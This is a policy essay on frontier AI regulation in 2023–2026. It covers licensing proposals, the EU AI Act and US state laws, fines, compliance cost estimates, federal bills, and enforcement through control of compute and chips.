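*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early case for licensing the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model often fail, and a stolen or leaked model spreads quickly. Penalties imposed after harm occurs may therefore come too late. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drugs and banks for similar reasons.

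The proposal covered release and possibly development too, since a company can use a model internally, or lose it to thieves, long before selling it. Under the standards Anderljung and colleagues suggested, a model might go through five steps:

1. Before training, the developer assesses the risks of the planned run and shows that it can protect the model from theft. It pays for security and may have to wait for permission.
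2. During and after training, it tests for dangerous capabilities and for whether the model reliably does what its developer intends. A bad result may mean more training.
3. Outside experts run their own tests. The finished model earns nothing in the meantime.
4. The regulator permits release, permits it with extra safeguards, or refuses. Safeguards can reduce performance, and a refusal can waste the whole investment.
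5. After release, the developer watches for new dangers and repeats the assessment when it learns of one or changes the model substantially. This can delay updates.

The delay depends on the regulator as well as the developer. Suppose five companies submit models on the same day to an agency that can review two at a time, and each review takes a month. The first two companies can release their models after one month, but the last has to wait three, even though the rule is supposed to treat them all alike. An agency with enough staff to review all five at once would impose the same one-month tax on everyone.

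### Arguments against licensing

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They warned that premature rules could become outdated and hinder safety research itself. Regulators who know less than the companies may come to depend on them, and compliance costs can protect large companies from new competitors. They suggested financial help for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry.

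Amodei had favoured transparency laws because nobody knew exactly which dangers to regulate. By June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had exposed serious cybersecurity risks, he considered the dangers definite enough for binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three.

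The comparison with aircraft is weakest for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Aviation regulators know much about why aircraft crash, whereas AI researchers still lack a settled test for this risk. A licence could therefore give false reassurance, because it would reliably show only that the company had completed the required tests and waiting period.

### Laws already passed

OpenAI openly called for licensing in 2023. Since then, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, regulators have moved towards requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The four main laws mostly follow that approach:

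| Law | Coverage | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
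| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

The EU's law is the strictest, because it requires developers of high-risk models to reduce the danger as well as describe it. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most leading American developers signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the part on safety and security.

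SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, since a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later policies. Companies design their own precautions, and government bodies check their claims.

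The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, was closer to licensing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

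Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### What the fines could deter

The maximum fine under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The smallest companies subject to the RAISE Act's main duties have annual revenue of $500 million, so a $1 million fine is 0.2% of their revenue for the year, or less than a day's sales. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is less than 11 minutes' sales.

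The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation. The EU counts revenue from all of a company's businesses, so Google faces a much larger maximum fine than a company that sells only AI.

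Suppose that holding back a model costs the $50 billion company 5% of its revenue, or $6.8 million a day, and that regulators catch half of all breaches. The expected fine under the EU's maximum would be $750 million, enough to outweigh the cost of a delay of up to about 110 days. Under New York's maximum, it would be $500,000, enough to outweigh the cost of a delay of less than two hours.

Prosecutors might count several violations, and the Commission might impose much less than its maximum, so the real difference could be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the value of the company's lead, which could be large enough to make even the European fine inadequate. Still, $1 million may be enough to enforce what the state laws now require, because publishing a framework costs little. A state that later required a delay of months would need a far larger penalty.

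Barring a model from the market is a stronger sanction. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describe a 2025 Senate bill that would have barred developers from selling an advanced system until it met federal safety criteria, and fined them at least $1 million a day for not complying. At the minimum fine, the company in the example would still save money by paying instead of waiting, so the ban on sales would have been the main deterrent.

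### Federal bills in December 2026

The Trump administration relies mainly on voluntary review. An executive order in June asked developers to submit frontier models for 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

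| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Models it finds dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous, including in an emergency |

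The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing scheme of the three. Under it, a developer could not release a model while the regulator was still undecided, whereas a power to block prevents a release only if the government acts before the developer does.

The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into them. The regulator could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that included developer liability, so this provision may be hard to pass.

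Auditors need some reason to be strict if developers can choose among them. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, required the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to be assessed by a licensed organisation. The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

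Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The department would have had to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

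Amodei had asked in June for safeguards against arbitrary or political decisions, and a court provides them. But a disaster could happen before anyone finishes proving in court that it is imminent. An emergency order that takes effect immediately, followed soon by a court hearing, would protect companies from abuse with less risk to everyone else.

None of the three congressional proposals is close to becoming law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help, but a bill would normally still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three proposals with a formal Republican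 backer.

Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

### Attempts to override state law

AI companies complain that different rules in each state are costly to follow, and several federal proposals would have replaced those rules. A strict law in one large state helps sustain an alignment tax because it applies to any covered developer that does business there, wherever the company is based, and few developers would give up New York or California. A federal law that overrides the state law lowers the tax for everyone unless it is at least as strict.

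The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of these laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override of state AI laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Their draft became the FRONTIER Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

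The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but generally let states regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that part.

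By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked for this in September, along with mandatory audits and government-set standards. States can meanwhile go further. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, but negotiators from both chambers must agree on it by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

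### Where enforcement could fail

A licensing agency needs people who can test each frontier model quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a federal approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity. It suggests that, because there are about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. That seems plausible, provided the agency can hire people who would otherwise work for the companies.

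State regulators depend heavily on companies' own reports, and even a company trying to be accurate can miss an incident, as Anthropic did in July. A regulator that receives only a summary is unlikely to notice the omission.

Models used only inside a company are even harder to regulate. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, but they don't need its approval. Because the state laws use revenue thresholds, a well-funded developer with nothing on sale could train a dangerous model without counting as "large". The July FRONTIER text had the same gap, because it required revenue of more than $50 million as well as high spending. Hidden AI systems also weaken restraint among competitors, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

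Even with full information, experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Under the July FRONTIER text, a risk was acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% expects losses of $50 billion and would allow release. One who puts it at 2% expects losses of $200 billion and would refuse. Current tests can't reliably distinguish between those probabilities, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Fixed requirements, such as a minimum period of testing, avoid some of this disagreement but may impose unnecessary costs on developers of safe models.

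### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could fill several of these gaps. They can examine a model before the company uses it internally, check the company's reports against the original records, and give a regulator expertise it may lack.

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose the terms of their access. They also said that a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings, and that each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements known. Having several evaluators would help with the suspicion that METR is too close to Anthropic, because a rival wouldn't have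 to rely on METR alone.

So far, companies have accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require every company to have independent monitors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor hired by the company is in a weaker position than the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act.

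The industry's main objection is confidentiality. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Regulators can reduce that risk by limiting sensitive details to the evaluators and the agency, but the evaluators must be free to tell the agency everything relevant to safety. If a company could cut material from reports to a regulator, as Anthropic did from METR's public report, it could hide the evidence needed to stop its model.

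Evaluators embedded in a company may think a model needs three more months of testing when the company doesn't. Unless a regulator can act on their view, they can only report it, and the company decides. Under licensing, their report could delay the release, because the company would need to satisfy the regulator first.

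## What regulation cost developers from 2023 to 2026

AI safety laws probably cost each frontier developer no more than a few million dollars a year between 2023 and 2026, a very small share of what a frontier model costs to train. No reliable public figure seems to exist for what any developer spent, so this conclusion rests on estimates that officials, campaigners and critics made before the laws took effect. The clearest loss of time came from export controls rather than safety laws, when a June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

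### Added costs, existing work and lost sales

Suppose a developer spends $20 million on testing and securing a new model. It would have spent $19 million of that anyway, to satisfy customers and keep its own promises, so the law has added $1 million. A regulator then delays the release by two weeks, and the company says it lost $100 million in sales. An opponent of regulation can use these figures to say that it cost $120 million, and a supporter can use them to say that it cost $1 million. The lost sales are the hardest to establish, because some customers will have bought two weeks later.

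The $19 million still matters for the alignment tax. If the company later wanted to cut its testing to keep up with competitors, a law that forbade the cut would sustain a tax of $20 million, though the law had added only $1 million to the company's costs. California's SB 53 could work this way, but only until a developer revises the safety framework the law requires it to follow.

### Estimates for the EU AI Act

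Critics of the EU's law often quote a compliance cost of 17%. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites this as the most that compliance might add to an AI system's total cost, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives it alongside a maximum of €400,000 per system. The 17% comes from a 2021 study, when the draft law had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which cost far less to build than general-purpose models. For a model costing €500 million, 17% would be €85 million, more than 200 times the €400,000 maximum.

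Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated the compliance cost for a high-risk system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The code of practice for general-purpose models contains no cost estimate.

The most detailed estimate for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, used its results to argue for stricter rules. It priced the European Parliament's draft, which was the most demanding version then under negotiation, and tried to count only work that developers were not already doing. That meant five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It drew on interviews with experts, published salaries and the costs of similar checks in other industries:

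| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because The Future Society assigned the full price of the chips to a single model, although a developer can reuse them for later models. If it had assigned only a quarter of the hardware cost to GPT-4, the share would rise from 0.22% to 0.7%.

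A bigger uncertainty is how much of the required work to count as work developers already do. For a company that already reduces serious dangers and secures its models as well as the final law requires, complying costs little more than documenting that work. A company that doesn't might need expensive new security, and there is no reliable estimate of that cost.

### Estimates for American laws

American officials have mostly estimated the cost to government. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected a July 2025 draft of SB 53 to cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, but gave no figure for developers. The bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The sponsors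 had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic (2025) also endorsed the bill, and it probably would not have done so if it had expected a heavy burden.

The Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would take as many as 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said this was far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The rule never took effect, so these estimates can't be checked against actual hours.

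Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, and used the same method for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The chatbots estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These estimates cover the original bill, which included regular audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which appears to be the most pessimistic of the chatbots' answers, includes 400 to 600 hours for writing safety protocols. The estimates are guesses by language models with no access to any company's records, but they were published by a critic of the bill and still amount to the work of only one or two employees.

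Official estimates may not be much better. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, in which auditors found that one was too low by as much as $270 million. Government analysts often relied on personal judgement, and hardly anyone checked the estimates after companies began to comply.

Some much larger estimates are for other kinds of law. Rinehart (2025) used chatbots to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over a decade. The bill would have covered ordinary businesses that use software to make important decisions, so its total cost could be very large even if it added little to the cost of training a frontier model.

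SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, imposed no compliance costs. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its requirements "not onerous", noting that they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. There seems to be no reliable estimate of what compliance would have cost.

### Compliance beside training costs and revenue

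A deliberately high estimate for one developer takes the most hours any chatbot gave for the RAISE Act, 2,810, and multiplies them by $395, the highest hourly rate Rinehart cites for contract engineers. The result is $1.11 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for frontier models in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars each. If one costs $500 million, then

$1.11 million ÷ $500 million = 0.22%.

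Even if the estimate were ten times too low, compliance would add only 2.2%. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and compliance costs will probably grow much more slowly, so compliance's share should fall.

The cost is even smaller relative to the revenue of the leading companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic took less than nine minutes to bring in the $1.11 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, just large enough for the main duties of the state laws to apply, would take about 19 hours.

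A dedicated regulator would cost developers more if they had to fund it. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission for frontier AI would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally paid from fees, assessments and penalties. If it cost $30 million and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $6 million, or 1.2% of the cost of the same training programme. The fee would still be affordable, but more than five times the cost of the paperwork.

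### Releases delayed or withdrawn

Companies have kept some products out of Europe and blamed its laws, but there is no clear public case of the EU AI Act or SB 53 delaying a frontier model's release worldwide. The two best-documented interventions came from the US federal government in June 2026, and neither relied on an AI safety statute.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreign person access to them. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not block only the people the order covered, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, while keeping its other models available. The department later allowed access for some trusted partners. It lifted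 the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. General access began returning the next day.

The cost of those 19 days is unknown and can only be estimated roughly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If losing the two models cut revenue by 5%, the suspension cost about $121 million, more than 100 times the high estimate for complying with the RAISE Act. If it cut revenue by 1%, the cost was about $24 million. Some customers may also have left for good, although Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition.

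OpenAI's case is less clear. On 26 June it began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 instead of a general release. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration had asked it to restrict access. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. It might not have felt free to refuse after just seeing a rival lose its best models, but Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic.

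Both companies disliked this way of regulating. Anthropic wanted a transparent process set out in law, and OpenAI said government control over access should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted by teiss). Their complaints were about who could use the models and when, rather than the cost of paperwork.

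The voluntary 30-day review in the June executive order has more predictable timing, but the full delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the review comes before a developer shares the model with trusted partners, who usually get it before the public does.

AI may make compliance work cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over tasks such as running tests, drafting reports and writing to regulators. Automation would not shorten a fixed delay, however, such as a six-month ban on distributing the weights of a developer's best model.

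### Whether the warnings came true

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed SB 53, while supporters of such laws described the burden as small. The burden of the laws that took effect has been closer to what supporters described. But legislators had already removed many of the most costly provisions, so the warnings about the original bills remain largely untested.

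SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would also have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the compute cost $500 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million and required annual audits from 2030, but legislators cut the maximum to $1 million and dropped the audits.

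Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027, so developers had little to pay for in 2026 except preparation. The amendments also removed a ban on releases that could have kept a developer from selling its model at all. Such a ban could have cost far more than the audits, since an outside evaluation of even the largest model would cost about €410,000 on The Future Society's figures.

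One industry group, AIN, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for work across New York in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Together, those sums are about what 2,810 hours of work would cost one developer at $125 an hour. AIN was presumably more worried about restrictions on releases, or stricter laws later, than about a year's paperwork.

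Supporters have overstated their case too. Gounardes (2025), a sponsor of the RAISE Act, argued that the objections to his bill were absurd because developers had signed the EU's code of practice. But the companies had to obey the EU's law whether they signed or not, and IAPP reported that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden". Signing shows that they preferred the code to other ways of proving compliance, but they might have preferred no law at all.

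Anthropic made the most dramatic prediction in June 2026, when it disabled its top-tier models after a US order limiting foreign access. It said that applying the order's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The government never applied the standard that widely, so this prediction was not tested either.

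Low costs so far are also poor evidence of what strict safety standards would cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel in American nuclear plants. Those requirements govern how builders construct a plant, whereas SB 53 mostly governs what a developer publishes about its model.

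## Control of computing power as a means of enforcement

A government could enforce a strict safety rule by cutting off the supply of AI chips to developers that break it. Even a very rich company could not treat that loss as just another expense. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A developer that got no new chips for a year would end it with about a quarter of the compute of a rival that started level and followed that trend. Most developers would probably accept several months of safety testing to avoid this.

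The United States restricts access to chips mainly to hold back Chinese AI, and does not yet make a developer's chip supply depend on the developer's safety work. Even so, these restrictions are the best evidence of how well a government can keep chips from a determined buyer.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared compute with the other things a developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people. They judged compute the easiest to control, for four reasons:

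- Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- Suppliers can exclude a buyer from it. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a leaked model.
- Regulators can count it, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.
- Very few companies can make the chips.

Compute controls are useful mainly for enforcing rules on training. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute, so a regulator that can detect a training run may still miss someone running a stolen model. A count of operations can show that a developer trained a large model, but not whether the developer tested it properly. Evaluators would still have to discover inadequate testing, and the threat of losing chips would then give the developer a reason to correct it.

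### Who could refuse supply

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the chip-making steps as of 2026. The entries for Nvidia and the cloud companies are older and come from Sastry and colleagues.

| Step | Main suppliers | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Nobody can equip new factories for the most advanced chips, but existing ones keep running |
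| Chip design | Nvidia (US), with over 90% of data-centre graphics chips in 2021–2023 | The buyer has to switch to another design |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), which makes almost all advanced logic chips | The designer runs out of chips to sell |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | The designer cannot complete its AI chips |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | TSMC, with no alternative of similar scale | The same |
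| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate outside China | The customer loses access at once |

If a company near the top of the chip supply chain refuses to sell, the refusal affects every developer, but slowly. ASML, for example, cannot know which developer will eventually use the chips its machines help make. A cloud company can suspend one customer the same day, but that customer may own chips or find another provider. To punish a single developer, a government would probably have to require chip designers, server makers and cloud companies all to stop supplying it.

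These suppliers make money by selling, so they are unlikely to refuse without a legal order, which would have to apply in several countries. American export law already covers many chips made abroad with American technology, which gives the US government some power over TSMC's customers without a new Taiwanese law. Governments can also change the price of compute instead of who gets it, which Jensen and colleagues found has mixed effects on safety.

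### The tools, from reporting to limits inside the chip

Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling compute by how close each is to practical use. The simpler tools are mostly available, and the strictest remain on paper:

| Tool | In use | Prototype or partial use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a compute threshold | EU and California laws | – | Independent measurement of training compute |
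| Customer checks by cloud providers | Billing records, suspension of accounts, checks for Chinese customers | Software that recognises AI training | Totals combined across providers |
| Export controls | Limits on chips and chipmaking machines | – | – |
| Chip location checks | Nvidia's own tool, at some data centres | Checks based on signal delay | A legal requirement for all advanced chips |
| Hardware that attests to or limits its work | Attestation by single chips | Attestation by large clusters | Expiring licences and off-switches |

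A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Developers calculate their own totals, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check them.

Cloud companies record each customer's chips, hours and network use for billing. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed them to verify foreign customers' identities and report very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Software can also use power and network data to predict whether a job is AI training. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a customer divides a job among several providers.

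Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, described the cost as feasible but not trivial, and recommended physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet, and the regulator then knows only that the chip has stopped responding.

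The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require location checks on chips. In March 2026 the chipmakers' trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Nvidia has since moved partway towards such checks voluntarily. On 1 December it said that "neocloud" providers outside the US, which are smaller companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies chips' identity and location for government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

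Hardware limits would be much harder to evade, because they would stay with the chip wherever it goes. Under one proposal, each chip needs a licence that expires, and without a new one it falls to 1% of its normal speed. A 30-day training run would then take more than eight years. Another design, FlexHEG, puts the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that runs at full speed until someone has a reason to slow it. This would suit a rule on pacing better than a simple off-switch would. According to the paper, however, enforcement hardware is still largely at the stage of policy proposals.

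Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, already counts its own operations and can prove which software it started with. But its secure mode did not work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop reliable limits, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no such safeguards.

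### Following one illegal training run

Suppose a law requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a company decides to train a model of that size without asking. In this invented case it uses 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the chip's top speed. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

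The company first has to get the chips. If it orders them from Nvidia or a large server maker, the seller has a record and may need an export licence. If it buys through several intermediaries who lie about the final user, the order may go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search, and the company needs only 1% of those.

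Large-scale AI training needs a building with about 10 megawatts of power. At that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building and visible from above. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A regulator that finds such a building still has to learn what happens inside. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, put the number of data centres of this size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines draw the same steady power.

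A company that trains a model on rented chips is easy to notice, because the provider has to bill it for so much use. Running 10,000 chips for 289 days takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the company owns the chips, there is no such bill, though an inspector, a suspicious electricity supplier or an employee who objects might reveal the training run. If nobody does, the company can finish the model and use it internally without announcing it.

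It could also divide the work among ten sites with 1,000 chips each. A site of that size needs the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, so satellite images are little help in identifying it. Chips usually need very fast connections to train a model together, but Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and training one this way would probably be slow and inefficient today. Using more sites also requires more staff, who might reveal the project.

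A regulator's best chances are therefore at the purchase and, for a single large site, at the building.

### How thresholds wear away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3² = 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the same H100s appear throughout:

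| Years later | Operations needed | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 322 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 36 days |

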